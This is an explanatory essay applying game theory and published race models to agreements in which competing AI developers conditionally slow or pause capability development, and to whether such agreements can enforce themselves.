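# Conditional restraint agreements among competing AI developers, and when they can enforce themselves

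## What a conditional restraint agreement is

A conditional restraint agreement requires each of several competing AI developers to limit how fast it develops capabilities, but only while enough of the others do the same. Restraint covers any deliberate limit of this kind, from a cap on the computing power a company uses for research to a full pause in training new models. Much of the current discussion is about pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety work keeps up with capabilities. The idea has support inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed a July 2026 petition for an international framework that could slow development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow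 down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Suppose the managers of a frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable in existence, think the technology is moving too fast for anyone to make it safe. They would be willing to slow down if their rivals did too. If the company slowed down alone, it would lose customers and influence, and the public would face much the same danger from a rival's model.

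The company could promise to stop on its own, as developers sometimes do for a few weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had halted some training for two weeks and Anthropic some of its own for several weeks, in both cases after security incidents involving their models. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining (the long first stage of training) for the company's next model. He called this very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By that estimate, pausing alone for half a year would usually use up a company's whole lead. An open-ended promise is even harder to keep. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could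 not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. Its main stated reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

A public appeal does not solve the company's problem either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the reason was that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so a pause would have given researchers time they could not use well. Both may be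 right, but even a developer that wanted to pause would still have had to guess what the others would do after the appeal.

### Three kinds of condition

Someone who says that a developer "would pause if necessary" may mean any of three conditions, each of which commits the developer to something quite different.

A condition on danger has the form "if the model can do X, we stop", where X might be giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer must pause even if every competitor is speeding up. Anthropic's original policy used this kind of condition.

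A condition on others' conduct has the form "if they stop, we stop". The developer must hold back once enough rivals do, whether or not any test has found a danger, but the promise requires nothing of it while they race, however alarming its own models are. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies and lists their commitments, recommends such promises for measures that would be good if every frontier lab took them but burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone. It says the lab should also explain how it could get assurance about the others. This matters because a developer that never specifies what would satisfy it can always say it is not yet sure.

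An agreement can also require both conditions: "if the model can do X, and they stop, we stop". *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme close to this. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models once they are told. They resume after investigating the capability and meeting defined safety thresholds. Companies therefore pause even if their own models have not failed a test, which would not happen if each company's promise depended only on its own models. Combining the two conditions makes a promise easier to give, since the developer has to stop in fewer circumstances, but it also lets a reluctant developer dispute either the test result or its rivals' behaviour.

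The trigger is the observable event that makes the agreed restraint begin, such as a failed capability test. The participation threshold is the number of developers, or their combined weight (such as their share of the world's AI chips), that must join before the limits bind anyone. If there are five developers and all five must join, the first four remain free to race until the fifth joins. Compliance means that a developer bound by the limits keeps to them. A company can join for the publicity and then not comply. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond, without being compelled by a court or government.

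### Five developers

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty precisely. In each period, each of five equal developers either restrains itself or races. A developer that restrains itself loses 3 in progress and revenue. Its restraint also makes the world somewhat safer, which is worth 1 to every developer, itself included. If all five race, each gets 0.

| How many of the other four restrain themselves | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing |
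|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

A developer that restrains itself alone gains 1 and gives up 3, for a net of −2. If all five restrain themselves, each gains 5 and gives up 3, for a net of 2. A developer that races while the other four hold back gains 4 and gives up nothing. In every row, racing leaves a developer 2 better off than restraint, because a developer that restrains itself bears the whole loss of 3 but gets only 1 of the 5 units of benefit, and its rivals get the other 4.

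A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is an equilibrium for all five developers to race, because one that switched to restraint would see its payoff fall from 0 to −2. It is not an equilibrium for all five to show restraint, because any one of them could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by racing. Each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, but all five prefer everyone showing restraint to everyone racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

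Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a race to the bottom on safety among AI companies as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They define cooperating as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so companies can cooperate and still compete hard on their products. The older definition of a collective action problem that they started from requires that each party gain by defecting regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do.

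The looser wording also covers the assurance game (or stag hunt), in which each party prefers to restrain itself if the others do and to race if they do not. The five developers would be in an assurance game if any developer that raced while the other four held back lost 3 from its payoff, leaving it with 1 instead of 4. Restraint by all five would then be an equilibrium, because 2 is better than 1. Racing by all five would also remain an equilibrium, because 0 is still better than −2. Which equilibrium they reached would depend on what each developer expected the others to do.

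Askell and colleagues give a rule for how confident a company has to be. Write *p* for the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperation is rational if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *b* from cooperating alone, *c* from defecting while the other side cooperates and *d* from mutual defection. To apply this to the example, suppose for simplicity that the other four developers move as a block. With the payoffs in the table the rule becomes 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 4*p*, and no value of *p* satisfies it. Complete trust in one's rivals does not help, because the more certain a developer is that they will hold back, the more certain it is of collecting the 4. With the 4 cut to 1, the rule becomes 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > *p*, and restraint pays once *p* exceeds two thirds. So measures that build trust, such as openness about what each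 company is doing, can be enough in an assurance game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

Competing AI labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, although Axios called their position a classic one and many people in the industry describe it the same way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that profit-maximising firms may race or hold back depending on how large the risk of disaster is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument about states considering a moratorium on superintelligence.

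The table also covers only one period, whereas developers face the same choice repeatedly. A developer that races today gains 2 but may lose its rivals' restraint afterwards. How much that later loss matters today depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 2 counts as 1.8 today if it comes in the next period and 1.62 if it comes in the period after that. At 0.3, it counts as 0.6 and 0.18. A developer that is short of money, or that expects someone to win the race soon, will behave as if its discount factor were low. Askell and colleagues consider repeated problems of this kind generally easier to solve than one-off ones, because the parties can build trust early and fear retaliation. They also warn that very rapid AI progress might make the situation more like a single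 round.

The example simplifies in ways that matter later. Real developers are unequal. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats AI development as many players choosing between restraint and advance, cautions that grouping labs, deployers and states together does not establish that one payoff model fits them all. Restraint also comes in degrees, and Askell and colleagues note that a company may fall short unintentionally, or in ways its partners cannot clearly classify as a breach.

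### What an enforcer would change

A court or regulator could change the payoffs directly. If a regulator fined every racing developer 3 per period, a developer would get −3 when all five raced and 1 when it raced against four restrained rivals. Restraint would be better by 1 in every row of the table, so developers would not need to trust each other. The regulator would still have to find the racers. If it caught half of them, the expected fine would be 1.5, less than the 2 that a developer gains by racing.

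Askell and colleagues think that outside pressure of this sort is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also benefit from reaching the market quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety. They also point to two programmes of industry self-regulation in the United States. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, possibly because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it. With only two programmes, this is weak evidence against schemes that rely on goodwill.

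A slowdown in AI has no such enforcer. Felstead wrote in June 2026 that there was no sign of an imminent US statute requiring developers to stop. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House accord that six American companies signed that September as a set of voluntary commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined legislation that would include speed limits, but the outline is not binding, and an American law would not reach Chinese developers. The companies also cannot rely on suing to enforce a contract, because a US court might treat a pact among competitors to stop development as illegal. Developers that want restraint soon therefore have to work out what they can sustain among themselves.

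The condition takes the place of a fine. Suppose that the five developers set a participation threshold of five and that everyone could see at once who was restraining itself. A developer that refused to join would release the other four and get 0, whereas one that joined and complied would get 2. No developer could get 4, because that requires the others to keep holding back. But 4 becomes possible again if a developer can join and then secretly resume the restricted work, which is called a breakout. How long it benefits depends on how quickly the others detect the breakout and respond, and detection costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries with voluntary entry, costly monitoring and secret advances. It finds that the pause can hold if each country's gain from it is at least the cost of enough monitoring to make a breakout unattractive.

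### The decisions a designer has to make

Anthropic observes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A designer must also settle other questions, and the order matters. For example, nobody can sensibly choose a participation threshold before estimating what joint restraint is worth to those who join.

1. What game are the developers in? In a prisoner's dilemma the agreement must make racing less attractive, while in an assurance game good information may do.
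2. Can restraint last without an outside enforcer, given how patient the developers are and how soon they would notice a breach?
3. How many developers must take part, and which ones?
4. What should the members do about developers that stay outside?
5. What exactly does the agreement restrict, and what starts and ends the restriction?
6. How do the parties check compliance, and who pays for the checking?
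7. What do they do after a breach, including one that they only suspect?
8. Does competition law allow the arrangement?
9. How do rivals begin, when each would rather not be the first to slow down?

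## Working out what game the developers are in

Which game a developer is in depends on whether it would rather race or restrain itself when all its rivals restrain themselves, and which it would prefer when they all race. The distinction matters because a remedy that works in one game can be useless in another.

| If rivals restrain themselves, it prefers to | If rivals race, it prefers to | Game | What would help |
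|---|---|---|---|
| race | race | Prisoner's dilemma, if it likes joint restraint better than joint racing | A change in the payoffs |
| race | race | Deadlock, if it likes joint racing better | Nothing, unless evidence of danger changes its mind |
| restrain itself | race | Assurance game | Good information about rivals |
| restrain itself | restrain itself | Harmony | No agreement needed |
| race | restrain itself | Chicken | A rule about who goes first |

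In the five-developer example, racing is always better because a developer that restrains itself loses 3 and gains only 1. The game changes if everyone gains 5 when all five restrain themselves and nothing when even one races. Joint restraint still gives each developer 5 − 3 = 2, and joint racing still gives each 0. But a developer that races while the other four hold back now gets 0 instead of 4, because it destroys the whole benefit. Each developer therefore does better by restraining itself if the others do, which makes this an assurance game.

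Racing by all five is still an equilibrium, because a developer that restrains itself alone loses 3. If *p* is the probability that all four rivals hold back, restraint is the better choice when 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.6. If each rival holds back independently with the same probability, that probability has to be above about 88%. Inspections or open records could give developers that much confidence in their rivals.

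Which version is more realistic depends on how the developers' risks combine. If each developer's work carries a separate chance of disaster, restraint by four out of five provides most of the safety, and the fifth can benefit without restraining itself. The all-or-nothing version is more realistic if one reckless developer can cause a disaster whatever the others do.

### Rivals, prizes and information

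*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working one. The term *e*, called enmity, measures how much winning matters, so at *e* = 1 losing to a rival whose AI works is as bad as a disaster.

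When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five run a 60% risk. Whenever *μ* is below *en*, every team would be better off if all took full precautions, yet each gains by skimping, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, full safety is the equilibrium and the teams need no agreement. So the game depends partly on how much speed the technology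 lets a team gain by taking risks.

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous in this model. With *μ* and *e* at 1, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% once everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates an agreement that relies on openness. But members of an agreement need to know whether their rivals are complying, not how capable they are, so a designer could try to reveal compliance without revealing capability.

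Extra teams usually add danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. Polborn (2025) found a broader exception in a model where players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival past some unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further players reduce recklessness. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. If that is right, someone designing an agreement would learn more from the attitudes of the most reckless developer than from the number of developers.

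*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market passes a critical size, after which they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

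More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the cutoff. With few firms, some of the extra resources can go into safety and reduce the risk, so a cap on computing power could backfire. With many firms, extra resources increase the risk, so the same cap could help.

### Firms that would rather go second

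All these models assume that going first is attractive. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, added a reason to wait. In their model, two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or later. Either system may be unsafe, and the risks are correlated because the firms build on similar technology. The first to deploy wins a larger share of the market, but its deployment also shows everyone whether its system is safe. A firm that waits can learn about its own system from its rival's deployment as well as from its own testing.

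When a system is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, the advantage of going first dominates and both firms may deploy too early. At higher risk, each firm would rather let the other test the system by deploying it, so fewer firms deploy than would maximise their joint profits. At still higher risk, neither deploys, and competition makes no difference.

Choi and colleagues also found that the rush to deploy can be either the only equilibrium or one of several. When there are several, they describe the rush as driven by fear of missing out. Each firm deploys because it expects its rival to, as in an assurance game, so reassurance could stop the rush. Reassurance would not be enough if the rush is the only equilibrium, and for that case they suggest reducing the advantage of moving first. The model suits product launches better than the training of very dangerous systems, because it assumes that a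 firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm.

### How much of the race comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressures that make labs go faster than they would jointly choose. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and a fixed 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means living with dangerous systems for more months.

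A racing lab has two reasons to move faster than the three labs would if they decided together. The first is the contest for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't make the prize bigger for the industry as a whole. The second is the hazard externality. A disaster at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, but a lab that speeds up considers only the loss of its own.

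Gan compares the forces by asking how large a cut in danger would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly chance of disaster added up over the period. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, the group accepts the month for a cut of *r*, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *π* at one half and *κ* at 0.075, the group requires a cut of 0.25 percentage points for a month's delay and a racing lab requires about 8.3. Of that, 0.25 is discounting, 0.5 is the hazard externality and 7.5 is the contest.

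| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share.)

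The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the gap to the contest. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters so much because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the damage gives every private gain from speed three times the weight, including the gain from winning the contest.

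Many of these numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also imposed the 50% research share and chose *κ* so that racing labs would pick it. The calculation therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that the real contest is that strong. The prize share, discount rate and growth of computing power are assumptions too. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* reproduces the 50% research share.

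The 69-month figure comes from a rule that almost completely halts capability research. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the common rule that is best for the labs gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe. The calculation leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else.

One lab's restraint achieves much less. If one of the three drops to the common-rule share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when all three observe it. The restrained lab now adds little danger, but the other two still compete with each other and ignore the losses they might cause. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about going first, because in their model rivals should slow down in response to one firm's credible commitment. In Gan's model,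 rivals respond to a small step by slowing down if the prize is large relative to the labs' other stakes and by speeding up if it is small. The chosen numbers are exactly on the boundary between the two responses.

A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the common pace would not hold in this model either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because the model has each lab choose one pace for the whole period, with no chance to react to the others later. Audits do not remove the incentive to speed up, so Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

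If every lab published each capability finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would voluntarily slow to a common pace. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are without gaining their rivals' abilities. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

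### How people behaved in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race for money. Each player ran a technology company and repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they tied.

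The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Joint restraint would therefore have left players slightly worse off in the 10% group and much better off in the 90% group.

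Yet people chose Unsafe often in every group. Among the 338 players in the main analysis, which starts from the second round, the average rate of Unsafe play was 64.0% at the 10% maximum, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

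An unplanned further analysis suggested that players responded mainly to each other. In one regression, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it next. The preregistered analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, found a weaker effect. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds were about 1.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, slightly short of statistical significance. The first estimate may be larger because some pairs were more reckless than others.

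The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the leader was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the regression included first-round choices. By the same estimates, after a round in which both chose Unsafe, the leader was slightly more likely to choose it again.

The finding that carries over best to AI developers is that people often respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when this greatly lowers their expected payoff. An agreement may therefore need to reassure its members early, before anyone starts to retaliate. But in this game only the winner faces the danger, so the results cannot show how people behave when one company's recklessness threatens everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also left commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments.

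### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many writers take it as obvious that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the race this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, which do form a prisoner's dilemma, and then disputes them. Its main objections are that racing raises the risk of disaster, that winning may be worth less than supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

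*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the most explicit calculation. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth *W*, losing to the other side costs *W*, and if neither builds, both get 0. With probability *q* the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides *D*. A side that builds while the other refrains can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Refraining is better if that is negative, which happens when

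*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, *q* has to exceed 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. If the other side builds anyway, building is always better in this model, because the danger is there regardless and only a builder can win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point, that delay offers no protection if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first. The race is thus a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is low and an assurance game when it is high. The essay argues that leading developers' own estimates make it an assurance game, noting that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%.

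This shows that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not establish that the race is an assurance game.

Passing the threshold may not be enough to make restraint worthwhile. Under Askell and colleagues' rule for cooperation, a side should refrain only if its confidence that the other will refrain exceeds (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a *q* of 11% makes the game one of assurance, but each side must be 90% sure that the other will refrain. At a *q* of 20%, each need be only 44% sure. An agreement close to the threshold would therefore need almost as much checking as one in a prisoner's dilemma.

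A lone builder may also face less danger than a racing one, because a company whose rivals have all stopped has time to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The essay uses the same *q* for both cases. Suppose instead that *q* is 12% in a race but 4% for a company working alone, with disaster again nine times as bad as winning is good. Building alone is then worth 0.6*W*, compared with 0 for joint restraint. If the other side builds, joining the race is worth −1.08*W* and refraining is worth −1.32*W*. Building is better whatever the other side does, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk in a race were 20%, joining would be worth −1.8*W*, so refraining would be the better reply to a rival that builds, and the game would be Chicken.

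For agreements about pace, the biggest gap is that developers seldom choose between building superintelligence and doing nothing. The labs Gan describes face a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, far above any threshold in the essay, and still would not keep a voluntary common pace. Each lab weighs the danger its own extra speed would add, while the others keep developing slowly, against what it would gain from that speed. A developer can believe that AI is terribly dangerous and still think its own acceleration would add little to the danger.

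The essay's assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster has the opposite effect. If a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause one, a second builder would add to the danger, and if the risk were high enough, a side would do better to refrain even while the other raced.

### Facts to collect

All this leaves the diagnosis to evidence about particular developers, who may not all be in the same game. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 2% and one that puts it at 30% can look at the same rivals and rank their options differently. A designer would want to know:

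- How much danger one developer adds by racing while the others hold back. An estimate of the total danger from AI does not answer this. In the five-developer example, it decides whether four restrained developers produce a benefit of 4 or of nothing.
- What a head start earns. Past releases could show how many customers a leader kept once rivals had caught up. If a head start counted for half as much in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to 49%.
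- How each developer compares a disaster with a defeat, and whether it matters which rival wins. A lab may mind losing to one competitor far more than to another.
- How close the developers are to each other, and how well they know it.
- How they have responded to each other's changes of pace. Whether rivals slowed down, carried on or sped up during Anthropic's delay in pretraining would be useful evidence, though six weeks is short.
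- Whether anyone gains by letting a rival deploy first.

Developers' statements are weak evidence on most of these points. In the original five-developer table, each rival that holds back adds 1 to the payoff of a developer that races, so a company that intends to race gains by persuading others that it would match their restraint. Support for binding rules is not much better evidence. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may favour common constraints because these relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. That reason applies as much in a prisoner's dilemma as in an assurance game. A developer's conduct is better evidence, especially what it does when it knows that its rivals are holding back and nothing stops it from racing.

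Until such evidence exists, it seems safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers turn out to be in an assurance game, they will have done some unnecessary checking. But in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that relies on reassurance alone gives every member a reason to break it from the first day.

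## Testing whether restraint can last without an outside enforcer

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer may hold back if racing now would lead its rivals to abandon restraint later. Whether that prospect deters it depends on how patient it is and how long it can cheat before the others notice.

### How quickly the others must notice

Suppose all five developers in the example follow the same rule: restrain yourself until you learn that someone has raced, then race for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A developer that complies gets 2 in every period. With a discount factor of *δ*, that is worth

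2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

A developer that cheats gets 4 a period until the others find out, *L* periods later, and 0 for ever after. That is worth

4(1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*).

Complying is at least as good when 2 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*ᴸ), which simplifies to *δ*ᴸ ≥ ½. This means a developer must value a payoff at the time of discovery at least half as much as the same payoff today.

| Months before the others find out | Lowest monthly discount factor that sustains restraint | Weight this gives to a payoff one year away |
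|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 50% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 71% |

Ordinary commercial impatience is a small obstacle. A company that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's would comply even if a breach took six and a half years to discover. A bigger obstacle is that there may be no next period. If each month brings a 10% chance of an event that ends the arrangement and leaves nobody anything further to gain, the monthly discount factor is at most 0.9, so a company would comply only if the others could discover a breach within about six and a half months.

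The threat is believable because all five developers racing is an equilibrium of the one-period game, so none of them would gain by declining to punish. Shorter punishments can also work if the developers are patient enough.

The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could impose. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version in which the players would also be willing to carry out the punishments for deviating. The theorem does not predict restraint, because racing for ever is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are.

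### Whether the race has a last round

The most serious objection to relying on future punishment is that a race somebody can win has a last round. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so everyone races in it. If everyone will race in the last round, nobody loses anything by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that when players know in advance how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last, the only equilibrium is to defect in all of them.

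Abraham and colleagues make the connection to AI: AGI arrives once, and then the game is over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "breakout" from any arms-control deal would be too easy, since a lead of months might become permanent. (*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the passage.)

The five-developer example shows how valuable a lead must be to make cheating worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.95, complying forever is worth 40, and cheating for six periods before discovery is worth about 21. If those six periods also give the cheater a 10% chance of an unbeatable lead, it will cheat when the lead is worth more than about 256 at the time of victory, which is over six times the value of permanent restraint. If the chance is 50%, a lead worth about 51 is enough. Restraint therefore depends most on whether the others can respond before a cheater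 has a good chance of winning.

One reply to the objection is that nobody knows which round will be the last. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in that round with probability *p*. Let *G* be the amount that accelerating alone adds to a country's expected prize if AGI does arrive, and *c* the cost to both countries of AGI that comes from an accelerated programme. Each round without AGI pays *C* under joint restraint, *D* under joint acceleration and *F* to a country that accelerates alone. A grim trigger sustains restraint if

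*c* + (*C* − *D*)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)*G* + (*F* − *D*)*p*.

With the per-period payoffs of the five-developer example (2, 0 and 4) and a *p* of 0.9, restraint lasts as long as *G* is below 144 + 10*c*. Even if *c* were zero, the extra prize *G* would have to equal 72 periods of joint restraint before cheating was worthwhile. At a *p* of 0.5, *G* has to be below 2*c*, so restraint depends entirely on the damage that reckless AGI would do. The model is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the countries' choices do not affect *p*. Restraint in the model therefore changes who is likely to win but never delays AGI. If restraint does postpone AGI, a cheater would lose more periods of joint restraint.

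Restraint can fail even without a definite last round, because the discount factor, the weight players give to future payoffs, can fall too low. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) gives an example in which this factor starts near 1 and gradually falls towards 0.5. Joint restraint pays 2 and joint racing pays 0. If racing against a restrained rival pays 4, restraint requires a factor of at least 0.5. The factor always stays above that level, so restraint can last for ever, provided the factor falls slowly enough. If racing against a restrained rival pays 5, restraint requires a factor of at least 0.6. However slowly the factor falls, it eventually drops below that level and both players race. Reasoning backward from that point rules out restraint in every earlier period.

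In that example, each player learns of a breach by the next period. If discovery took two periods, even the payoff of 4 would require a factor of about 0.71, and restraint would unravel. A developer that thinks each month is more likely than the last to decide the race is in much the same position. Members who would keep an agreement today may expect to break it in a year, and that expectation can be enough to make them break it now.

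Benoît and Krishna argue that restraint depends on whether the developers can still threaten a cheater in the final stage. They can if that stage has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the usual five-developer payoffs apply for many periods, followed by two closing periods of the all-or-nothing version, in which a single racer destroys the whole benefit of restraint. Joint restraint (worth 2) and joint racing (worth 0) are then both equilibria in each closing period. The developers can therefore plan to hold back at the end if everyone has complied and to race if anyone has cheated. If they learn of a breach by the next period, cheating in the last ordinary period gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each closing period. The discounted losses at least match the gain if *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1, that is, if *δ* is at least about 0.62.

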